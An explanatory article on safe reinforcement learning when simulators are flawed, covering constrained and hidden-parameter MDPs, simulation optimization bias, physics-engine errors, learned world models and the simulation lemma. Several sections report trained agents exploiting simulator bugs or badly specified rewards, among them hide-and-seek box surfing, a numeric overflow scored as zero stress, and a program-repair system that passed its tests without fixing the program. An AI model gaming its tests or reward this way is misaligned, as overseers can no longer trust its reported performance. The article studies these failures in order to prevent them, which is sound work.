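# Safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics are partly unknown and the simulator is flawed

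## The task: training in a simulator, acting safely in the real world

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total score. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk, to fly racing drones and to steer robot arms. They mostly train the controller in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, and then copy it to the real machine. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that studies how to get a controller that does its job without collisions, falls or damage. The move from simulator to machine makes this hard, because nobody knows the real machine's properties exactly and every simulator gets some of the physics wrong.

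### States, actions and returns

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, listed in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025). The state s describes the situation at one moment, and the action a is what the controller does in it. The transition dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. The reward R(s, a) scores the step, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

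A policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects in an episode, one run from start to finish. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over everything random.

Now take a cart that rolls up to a mark, locks its wheels and must come to rest within d = 2 m. Its state is its position and speed. The choice that matters is how fast it arrives at the mark, and the reward is that speed, because a faster cart delivers more. Once the wheels lock, friction slows the cart at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction (the friction force divided by the cart's weight) and g is 9.81 m/s². A cart that arrives at speed v therefore slides v²/(2μg) before it stops, and the highest safe speed is √(2μgd). The cart's mass cancels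 out. The floor has μ = 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, each with probability one third, and no sensor on the cart shows which. The highest safe speeds on the three floors are 3.43, 4.85 and 5.94 m/s, and a cart that arrives at one of them slides this far:

| Speed at the mark | Slide at μ = 0.3 | Slide at μ = 0.6 | Slide at μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.43 m/s | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.67 m |
| 4.85 m/s | 4.00 m | 2.00 m | 1.33 m |
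| 5.94 m/s | 6.00 m | 3.00 m | 2.00 m |

Training with μ = 0.6 in the simulator produces a policy that arrives at 4.85 m/s and stops right at the 2 m limit in every run. On the slippery floor, the same policy overruns every time. It needs 4 m to stop and passes the 2 m limit at 3.43 m/s.

### Why the trials happen in a simulator

A two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk steadily. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that this would take months of continuous running on hardware. The robot would wear out its joints and fall many times, and someone would have to stand by to reset it. Even then, it would seldom encounter the rare disturbances that a safe gait has to withstand. In a simulator, a fall does no damage, training runs faster than real time, and the trainer can read the robot's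 exact state, which real sensors never provide.

Training in simulation has become very fast. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoid robots in a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card, then ran them on the real robots. The training used thousands of simulated robots in parallel, on rough ground and under random pushes. In the working routine they describe, engineers train a policy, run it on the hardware, discover something the simulator lacks, correct the simulator and train again from the start, repeating this until the policy is reliable. Faster training shortens each cycle, but each cycle still puts a policy with undiscovered faults in control of a real machine. Da and colleagues count fatal crashes of self-driving cars among the consequences of mismatches between simulator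 and reality.

### Hidden parameters

The cart's friction coefficient is a hidden parameter, meaning a property of the environment that affects its dynamics but that the controller cannot observe. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) formalizes such problems by adding a parameter, here written φ, to the ordinary dynamics, which become T(s′ | s, a, φ), and a prior probability distribution over its possible values. The value of φ is drawn from the prior at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next one. The paper's example is a batter who picks up bats of various lengths and weights. A bat's length does not change mid-swing, and the batter knows when they have a new bat.

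The dynamics of real machines can change as floors get wet and brakes wear, so later formulations let the parameter vary. In *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), it changes from one episode to the next. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the parameter its own transition rule, so that it can change during an episode.

For any one value of φ, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and the usual methods solve it. But the controller doesn't know φ. A cart that reaches the mark at 4.85 m/s has the same position and speed readings on all three floors, yet it will stop after 1.33 m on one floor and after 4 m on another. The full state is the pair (s, φ), and the controller sees only s, so the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that it is a fairly mild one, because φ stays constant during a task, so old evidence about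 it stays valid and accumulates.

Partial observability changes which behaviour is best. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which always works if read correctly. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training settles on the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking is the better strategy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

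The cart can also peek, by braking briefly before it reaches the mark. This reveals which speed is safe when the friction is unknown, but only wastes speed when the friction is known, so a policy trained separately for each floor would never do it. To use what the braking reveals, a policy needs either some memory of what has happened or a belief, meaning a probability for each possible φ that it updates as the machine moves. Before any braking, the cart's belief is one third for each floor.

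Ghosh and colleagues also measured what goes wrong without memory. They turned image recognition into a game in which a program guesses a picture's label until it is correct and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned the training pictures, but when it guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess at every step. A variant that moved to its next most likely label after each wrong guess scored the same in training but did better on new pictures.

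### Costs and budgets

Return alone is a poor way to express "do not overrun". A designer could subtract a penalty for each accident, but would then have to guess the price at which the policy stops trading accidents for speed. The constrained MDP keeps the two apart. It adds a cost c(s, a), a signal that counts harm, and a budget B, the most of it that the designer allows. In the commonest form, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the task is to

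maximize J(π) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B.

The cart incurs a cost of 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Arriving at 3.43 m/s has an expected cost of 0. At 4.85 m/s the expected cost is one third, because one floor in three is slippery, and at 5.94 m/s it is two thirds. With a budget of 0.1, a cart that always uses the same speed must keep to 3.43 m/s. With a budget of 0.35, it may arrive at 4.85 m/s, even though it would then overrun on every approach in a building with slippery floors. The expected cost averages over floors as well as runs, so a small risk everywhere can have the same expected cost as certain failure in one place.

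Wachi and colleagues list stricter forms of the limit, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and limits that must hold with probability 1. When an episode can contain many unsafe moments, the expected number of them is at least the probability of one or more, so a budget on the expected number also caps that probability. The cart can overrun only once, so the two are equal and switching to a limit on the probability gains nothing. Imposing the limit separately for each floor does help. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden parameters with costs in a constrained hidden-parameter MDP, and limits the average cost per time step for a given value of φ. A limit of that kind rules out 4.85 m/s because of the slippery building, however rare such buildings are.

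The averaged version also depends heavily on the prior. If only one floor in ten were slippery, the expected cost of driving at 4.85 m/s would drop from 0.33 to 0.1, and the faster cart would meet a budget it had exceeded, with no change in its behaviour. In *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post from his graduate seminar on feedback and learning, Ben Recht asks what it means to sample the coefficient of friction of a surface, and which distribution would be the right one. The cart example simply assumes three equal chances, but for a real warehouse someone would have to justify the probabilities.

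### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. To measure its dynamics part, one takes the states and actions that occur in reality, compares the next states that the simulator predicts with those that really follow, and averages the discrepancy:

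E[ D( T̂(· | s, a) ‖ T(· | s, a) ) ].

Here the hat marks the simulator's version, and D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. A similar formula covers the sensors. The performance gap for a given policy π is the absolute difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality, |Ĵ(π) − J(π)|.

A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap when the simulator's errors don't affect anything the policy depends on. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found an example in cartpole, a standard test problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Varying the pole's mass and length changed how it moved, but the best policy stayed the same: if the pole falls to the left, push the cart left. For the braking cart, the same error in friction can be harmless at one speed and cause an overrun at another. Suppose that μ is 0.6 in the simulator and 0.3 on the real floor. At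 3.43 m/s, the cart slides 1 m in simulation and 2 m in reality, and it stops in time in both. At 4.85 m/s, it stops in time in simulation but overruns in reality.

In that example, the cart's reward is its speed at the mark, which is the same in simulation and reality, so the performance gap in return is zero even for the cart that overruns. The difference appears only in the cost. Da and colleagues define their gap for any performance metric, and safety work has to measure it for expected cost as well as return. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but a small gap is not a goal in itself, since a cart that never moves has a gap of zero.

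Feedback, the continual correction of actions from new measurements, is one reason why policies tolerate bad models. In the post *Small World Models* (2026), Recht discusses pairs of systems that behave quite differently when left alone but identically under control. One such pair is x′ = 1.1x + u and z′ = 0.5z + 0.4u, where u is the control input and a prime marks the next state. Without control, a single push makes x grow without limit, while z dies away. If u is set to minus the current state, both shrink to a tenth of their value at every step.

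Two systems can also behave alike in open loop, meaning without feedback, but very differently once a controller is connected. In an example by the control theorist Karl Åström that Recht cites, one of the two fails catastrophically because a filter between controller and machine slightly weakens the frequencies needed for stability. Recht doubts that such cases are common in small robots, but they are still a reason not to judge a simulator by how well it replays recorded motion. A tiny error in one place can matter more than a factor-of-two error elsewhere, and he thinks it is usually impossible to know in advance which errors will matter.

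### Wrong numbers and missing physics

So far the cart's simulator has had the right equation but the wrong value of μ. Control engineers call this parametric uncertainty. In *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*, lecture slides on systems with one input and one output, Schuster (2020) writes it as an interval around a central value. For the cart, that is μ = 0.6·(1 + 0.5Δ), with Δ between −1 and 1. Schuster distinguishes this from unmodelled dynamics, where the equations leave something out, either deliberately or because the process isn't understood well enough. According to Schuster, any model of a real system has some unmodelled dynamics.

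Suppose that the cart's brakes take 0.2 s to engage and the simulator has no such delay. On the slippery floor, a cart arriving at 3.43 m/s now rolls 0.69 m before the wheels lock and stops after 2.69 m. It overruns even though its speed is safe for the worst floor on the list, according to the formula. If an engineer measures the 2.69 m and adjusts friction to match, the result is μ = 0.22. The simulator then looks calibrated, but at 1 m/s it predicts a stop in 0.23 m where the real cart takes 0.37 m. No value of μ fits both speeds. Once someone thinks to add a delay to the simulator, its length can be found by ordinary measurement. Until then, estimating friction more carefully does not help.

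Many transfer experiments test only simulators with wrong parameter values, which limits how much their results can be trusted. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) uses a second simulator with the same equations in place of reality, so fitting the parameters was almost certain to work. The paper acknowledges that on real hardware the dominant error is the mismatch that such fitting cannot remove, which comes from unmodelled friction, backlash, delay and contact. Training across many random parameter values has the same limitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that such variation covers neither unmodelled contact nor errors in how the machine executes commands, and concludes that engineers must test transfer directly on the real machine.

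Even when the equations are right, it may be impossible to determine their parameter values. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a four-legged robot on ice, where it can be hard to tell whether the ground is slippery or the motors have degraded. Similarly, if a cart slows at only 2.9 m/s², the cause could be a slippery floor or worn brakes. The cause doesn't matter for the next stop on the same floor, but it does once the cart reaches a floor with better grip. There, the cart could safely go faster if its brakes were good, but not if they were worn.

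### The order of work

Engineers who want to put such a policy on a machine work in roughly this order. They find where a policy can exploit errors in the simulator, which may be a physics engine or a neural network trained to predict motion, and remove the behaviour that does so. They calibrate the simulator against measurements, train across the range of dynamics consistent with those measurements, and build the cost budget into the training. Before release, they deliberately search for failures and estimate real performance from the few real trials available. In operation, the machine infers its hidden parameters as it moves, while a shield checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. Some machines also keep learning in operation, where every exploratory mistake happens on real hardware.

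## Why policies exploit simulator errors

A simulator overrates some policies and underrates others, and training picks out the overrated ones. The simulated return of a policy π is the sum of two parts,

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π),

where J(π) is its return on the real machine and e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. During training only the sum is available. A policy can reach a high score by doing the task well or by behaving in a way that makes e(π) large, and a search for the highest score rewards both equally. When the score comes only from the error, the behaviour is a simulator exploit. This takes no fault in the learning algorithm, and a stronger algorithm tends to find exploits sooner.

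### The best score is too high

Suppose an engineer compares 100 policies that would all do equally well in reality. The simulator misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is right on average for any single policy, but the engineer picks the policy with the highest score, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5. The chosen policy therefore looks about 2.5 better than it is, on average. The largest error averages 3.2 among a thousand policies and 4.9 among a million. Real candidates resemble one another, so they share part of their errors and the largest error is smaller on average than these figures, but training goes through a great many policies.

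A policy that really is better can lose out in the same way. If one of the 100 policies is better than the rest by 2, twice the typical error, it still ranks first only about a third of the time.

Hobbs and Hepenstal proved in 1989 that a common kind of planning problem, the linear program, has this optimistic bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to robots and called it the simulation optimization bias. In their setting, the engineer draws n values φ₁, …, φₙ of the physical parameters from a probability distribution and trains on the average return over those n simulators, Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, φᵢ). The true objective J(π) is the average over the whole distribution. For a fixed policy, Ĵₙ(π) is correct on average. For the best-scoring policy it is too high:

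E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] ≥ max E[ Ĵₙ(π) ] = max J(π),

where each maximum runs over all policies. To see why, fix any policy π′. Whichever simulators the engineer draws, the highest score is at least the score of π′, so the average highest score is at least J(π′). That holds for every π′, including the truly best one. (It is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to the maximum because the maximum is a convex function.) The bias is the left side minus the right.

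The braking cart shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an approach has a return equal to its speed if the cart stops in time and zero if it overruns. Averaged over the three equally likely floors, the return is 3.43 for arriving at 3.43 m/s, 3.23 for 4.85 m/s, and 1.98 for 5.94 m/s, so the slowest speed is best. An engineer who trains on one randomly drawn floor gets the ideal speed for that floor. The simulated return then averages (3.43 + 4.85 + 5.94)/3 = 4.74, so the bias is 4.74 − 3.43 = 1.31. The resulting policies average only 2.88 across all the floors. If the engineer draws two floors and trains on both, the simulated return averages 4.18 and the bias falls to 0.75. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, adding simulators never increases the bias.

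### SPOTA: a rule for when to stop training

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because the formula contains the return of the truly best policy. Muratore and colleagues work instead with the optimality gap, the return that a given policy loses against the best one, which they can estimate from above. Their algorithm is called SPOTA, short for Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment. It measures how much other policies gain from training on simulators that the candidate has never met. One round goes as follows:

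1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set, start from a copy of the candidate and train it further on the new set. The result is a reference policy. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and the same noise, and record the reference's lead.
4. Compute an upper 95% confidence bound on the average lead by resampling the recorded values. If the bound is below a threshold fixed in advance, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise enlarge the sets and start another round.

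A candidate policy that scores well only because of quirks in the simulators it was trained on should do clearly worse than the reference policies on other simulators. This check takes a lot of extra simulation, because with the published settings four fifths of the simulated experience goes to training the reference policies, which are never used on a real machine.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two table-top machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. They trained the policies only in simulation and ran them unchanged on the hardware, which is called zero-shot transfer. A standard algorithm, trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines its policies failed in all but two trials with the plate and in every trial with the cart. SPOTA's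 policies succeeded in most trials, as did those of EPOpt, an earlier method that also trains across randomly varied simulators but lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for varying the simulators, known as domain randomization, but much weaker evidence for the stopping rule.

The rule's guarantee holds only if the real machine is like a draw from the distribution of simulators. If all the simulators lack a brake delay, the reference policies exploit the omission as the candidate does, and their recorded lead over the candidate stays small. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their cart may be an example. It showed a larger gap than the plate, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear wheel. The estimate also depends on good reference policies. If the further training in step 2 fails to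 find improvements that exist, the candidate passes too easily.

### Where physics engines go wrong

The argument about the bias treats errors as random, but those of a physics engine, the program that computes how simulated bodies move, are mostly systematic. The same movement produces the same wrong result every time, so a policy can come to rely on it. Many of the recorded cases come from digital evolution, in which a program copies designs, varies them at random and keeps those with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in that field. They were chosen from 90 submissions for being interesting, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

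**Missed collisions.** Physics engines compute positions at fixed intervals, and the simplest ones check for overlap only at those moments. A fast object can therefore pass through a thin wall without the engine detecting a collision, an error called tunnelling. With a time step of 10 ms, a point-sized cart moving at 10 m/s advances 10 cm per step, so it passes through a 5 cm wall from half of all starting positions. For a wall of thickness w, a speed v and a time step Δt, the fraction of collisions missed is 1 − w/(vΔt) whenever the cart travels further than w in a step. For this wall and time step, the fraction is zero at 5 m/s, 16% at 5.94 m/s (the fastest speed in the braking example) and 75% at 20 m/s.

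A policy that can shift its starting point by 5 cm can turn that even chance of passing through the wall into a certainty. Halving the time step to 5 ms prevents this at 10 m/s but doubles the computation, a trade-off that Aljalbout and colleagues describe for simulators in general. A cart 30 cm long would overlap the wall at some step even without this change, so the problem mostly affects small, thin or very fast parts.

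**Interpenetration.** Many engines let bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart with a simulated spring. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and a 1 kg body hits the floor at 1 m/s. In one 10 ms step, the body sinks 1 cm. The spring then pushes with 1,000 N for the whole next step, changing the body's speed by 10 m/s, so it leaves the floor at 9 m/s. Its kinetic energy rises from 0.5 J to about 40 J. With a 1 ms step, the body slows gradually and leaves at about the speed at which it arrived. Engineers soften the spring and add damping to prevent this, but a policy can still exploit the error if it finds a single speed or posture for which the settings fail.

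Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that evolved to exploit an error caused by long time steps in the simulator. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that corrected this made them vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers then raised the damping, set a minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

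**Numerical integration.** A physics engine approximates continuous motion in discrete steps. The simplest way, the Euler method, treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a weight bobbing on a spring, this adds energy that has no physical source. With 10 ms steps, the energy grows by 0.4% per step if the weight bobs once a second and by 39% if it bobs ten times a second. A policy can therefore gain energy by moving fast. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures with an engine of this kind, and some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Others, which he was evolving to jump, knocked two corners of their own bodies together, triggering a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

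An optimizer can exploit even the format in which a simulator stores numbers. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on plane and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, which was scored as no stress.

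According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators treat a motor as delivering the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion. A real motor takes time to respond and doesn't respond to very small commands, and its maximum torque drops when the battery voltage sags under load. A policy trained with the ideal motor learns to use strength and speed that the real machine lacks. It may keep its balance by reversing the torque at every time step, or make a jump that needs more torque than the motor can produce on a half-empty battery.

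**Missing delays.** The braking cart gained 0.69 m of floor from a simulator that left out a 0.2 s brake delay. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) describes the same problem on a real robot arm that had to swing a tool to a chosen angle while holding it, partly by loosening and tightening its grip. The first policies came from a simulator that Antonova and Cruciani considered fairly realistic, but that executed commands almost instantly and precisely. On the real arm these policies failed completely, and the tool swayed in random directions and fell. Antonova and Cruciani then wrote a much simpler simulator with random delays and noisy arm and finger movements. Its policies succeeded in about 93% of trials with the tool whose friction they had estimated, and in about 83% with a second tool of a different material. The two simulators differed in more than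 their delays, so the comparison does not prove that delay was the cause, but it does show that detailed physics in one part of a simulator does not make up for a careless model of how the robot carries out its commands.

**Missing damage.** Simulated gears seldom wear, overheat or break, so policies aren't penalized for rough handling. If a solid wall stood at the end of the cart's 2 m, the cart would come to rest within that distance at any speed, as the task requires. Training would then make the cart enter as fast as it can. At 5.94 m/s on the slippery floor, it would hit the wall at 4.85 m/s, as hard as if it had fallen from a height of 1.2 m, and the simulator would record a successful stop.

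How much simulator errors matter depends on the task. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) cites Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, on why walking transfers from simulation so much better than hammering a nail: "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer shifts in the hand with every blow, and a small error in the simulated forces is enough for training to settle on a grip that works only in the simulator. People are even harder to simulate. Simulated pedestrians usually follow fixed patterns with a few simple reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about them. For instance, if the simulated pedestrian always steps aside, the policy receives no penalty for driving straight at people.

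### Hide-and-seek

The best-known modern case is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place.

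Baker and colleagues did not expect any further strategies. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator, unlike reality, let agents push themselves along whether or not they touched the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. A summary of the project on Packt Hub, a technology news site, also lists cruder faults. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upwards.

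An inspection early in training can miss an exploit that appears later. The box trick took about 90 billion time steps to appear, or about 375 million episodes of 240 steps each, so an inspection after 100 million episodes would have found no sign of it. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before building a shelter, and teams of one or two often ran out of time to finish, even though the trick they were defending against cannot happen outside the simulator.

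### Wrong physics and wrong goals

Some famous stories of cheating in simulation involve no physics error. When Sims first tried to evolve creatures that moved on land, he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They grew tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault. The physics was right, since a real tower would topple just as fast, but the score did not measure walking. Sims had to let the creatures settle before the measurement began. Peter Krcah, who wanted creatures that jump, first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity and occasionally got motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures grew into a long pole with a heavy head, tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, for scores almost ten times better than before.

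One can distinguish a simulator exploit from a badly specified reward by asking whether the unwanted behaviour would still score well in a perfect simulator. A high score there suggests that the reward is badly specified, and otherwise the policy is exploiting a simulator error. An exploit opens a gap between simulated and real return, so comparing the two reveals it. The comparison can miss a badly specified reward, because the machine may behave the same way in reality and receive the same reward. Improving the simulator's physics won't fix the reward either.

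Some exploits involve both a flawed simulator and an incomplete reward. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by the physicists' own energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The model gave the wrong energy for that arrangement, and nothing in the score ruled out impossible ones. The physicists patched the model, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The cart that stops against a wall is also a mixed case, since the simulator leaves out damage and the reward doesn't penalize impact. Here the designer can fix the reward by penalizing hard impacts, even if the simulator still doesn't model damage.

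Strange behaviour does not prove that either fault is present. Cully and colleagues searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, covering every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but in simulation the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Training on real hardware does not remove the problem. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at that laboratory's temperature, and it got worse when he removed components that had no connection to the main circuit. A single chip is only one sample of the hardware, just as the cart's single simulated floor was only one sample of possible floors.

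### Language-model agents in simulated software

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, also train and take tests in simulated surroundings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the mismatches by the parts of a decision process, as Da and colleagues did for robots:

- **Observation:** real users make typing errors and write in many languages.
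- **Action:** real collections of tools contain duplicates and near-duplicates.
- **Transition:** real services time out or return incomplete data, where simulated ones answer at once.
- **Reward:** training usually scores whether the answer is right and ignores time and money.

Training in which every tool call succeeds gives an agent no incentive to learn to check or retry, much as the cart had no incentive to allow for its brakes. Liu and colleagues report that the tool-calling error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, while the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language where the tool expected English.

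*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four gaps on 199 short tasks with 21 models. Typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, which is consistent with the figures for Chinese because a change of language is a much larger disturbance. Temporary tool failures reduced accuracy by about 30%, and misleading information about what tools do, what they cost or how fast they are reduced it by about 40%. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Zhou and colleagues then retrained a small model on deliberately disturbed tasks, the counterpart of varying a simulator's friction. This closed about 27% of the gap for tool failures, even though the training included no such failures. Most of the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

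Lee argues that programming and mathematics suffer least from gaps between simulator and reality, because a programming language has exact rules and a proof checker can verify a proof. This makes the transitions accurate, but the reward can still be wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe an automatic program-repair system that several times got perfect scores on its tests without fixing the program. The computer executed every instruction correctly, and the error was in what the tests measured.

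## Policies trained inside learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recorded motion to predict the next state, whereas a physics engine computes motion from equations that someone wrote. Engineers use learned simulators when the equations are incomplete or slow to compute, or when they have recordings of a machine but cannot experiment on it freely. The network can learn effects that nobody thought to model, such as the braking cart's 0.2 s delay, if the recordings contain them. Its predictions are unreliable in states where recordings are scarce, and ordinary training does not keep a policy out of those states.

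*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system of this kind, the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The state consists of 45 numbers that describe the motion of the body and its 12 joints. The network reads the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 0.02 s ahead. To train a policy, a program feeds each prediction back into the network as if it were a measurement, together with the policy's next command. It does this for 100 steps, or 2 s of motion, in 4,096 simulated robots at once. Researchers call such a run a rollout and the motion in it imagined.

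### How small errors grow

Suppose a network predicts the braking cart's speed 50 times a second on the slippery floor, and each predicted speed is 0.003 m/s too low. At 3.43 m/s this is an error of less than 0.1%. But the errors add up over the 58 steps of braking, so the simulated cart stops after 1.90 m instead of 2.00 m. Training then raises the speed to 3.52 m/s, at which the cart slides 2.00 m in the learned simulator but 2.10 m on the real floor.

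In this example every step adds the same error. Errors can also grow from step to step, because a slightly wrong state becomes the next input, and the network may predict less accurately from it than from a real state. How much this happens depends on the training. Teacher forcing trains the network to predict each step from the true recorded state before it. The Robotic World Model instead trains the network on its own eight-step rollouts, so that it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

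Singh compared networks trained one step ahead (teacher forcing) with networks trained on eight-step rollouts, using ten simulated recordings of 20 s each and testing each network on recordings it had not seen. Teacher forcing was slightly more accurate one step ahead, but after 368 steps its error was 5.9 times as large as that of rollout training. Over 2 s, a small difference between two starting points grew about 3.4-fold in the networks trained one step ahead and shrank to about 0.4 of its size in those trained on rollouts. One-step error, the usual test of a learned simulator, therefore favours the method that is less accurate over long rollouts.

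*Rollback* (2026) describes such drift in a robot curling task. A stone had stopped at the centre of the target, and the learned simulator slowly moved it to the edge. The simulator then brought a second stone into the target while the real second stone was still sliding. Errors like these change the score of an imagined shot, and the policy trains on those scores.

### The simulation lemma

A classic result by Kearns and Singh from 2002, the simulation lemma, limits how far these errors can distort a policy's return. It measures the simulator's error by the total-variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution of the next state, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and r_max. Then, for every policy,

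|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γ ε r_max / (1 − γ)².

This follows from comparing a run of the policy in the simulator with a run in reality from the same start. The two runs can be matched so that they diverge at each step with probability at most ε. Once they diverge, their remaining returns differ by at most r_max/(1 − γ), the return from collecting the highest reward forever. Each step therefore contributes at most γ ε r_max/(1 − γ), and the discounted sum over all steps gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

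With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the simulator's per-step error ε is 0.001, each step adds at most 0.099 to the error in a policy's estimated return. The total error is then at most 9.9, about a tenth of the highest possible return. With γ = 0.9, which makes the effective horizon ten times shorter, the same ε gives an error of at most 0.09 out of a possible 10, or less than 1%.

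The bound is somewhat too large, because it lets the two runs part again after they have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting and got

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ r_max · [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ],

which is 9.0 in the example. The difference matters more for poor simulators. At ε = 0.02 the original bound is 198, more than any policy can earn, and the new one is 66. Lobel and Parr also proved that no smaller bound is possible, with a case that translates easily to a walking robot. In the simulator the robot earns 1 at every step for ever. In reality it falls with probability 0.001 per step and earns nothing afterwards. Its simulated return is 100 and its real return is 91.

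The lemma holds for any signal with a fixed range, so it applies to cost as well as reward. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the same simulator can understate the expected cost by 9.0, so it can't be used to check a budget of 0.1. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can also fall short of the best policy for the real environment by up to twice the bound.

In practice nobody knows ε, because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the recorded data. The average error on recorded data is no substitute for it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the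 policy whose simulated and real returns differ most. Finding that policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, whose reward is a second network's estimate of the simulator's one-step error. In continuous-control tests, this method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter to policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

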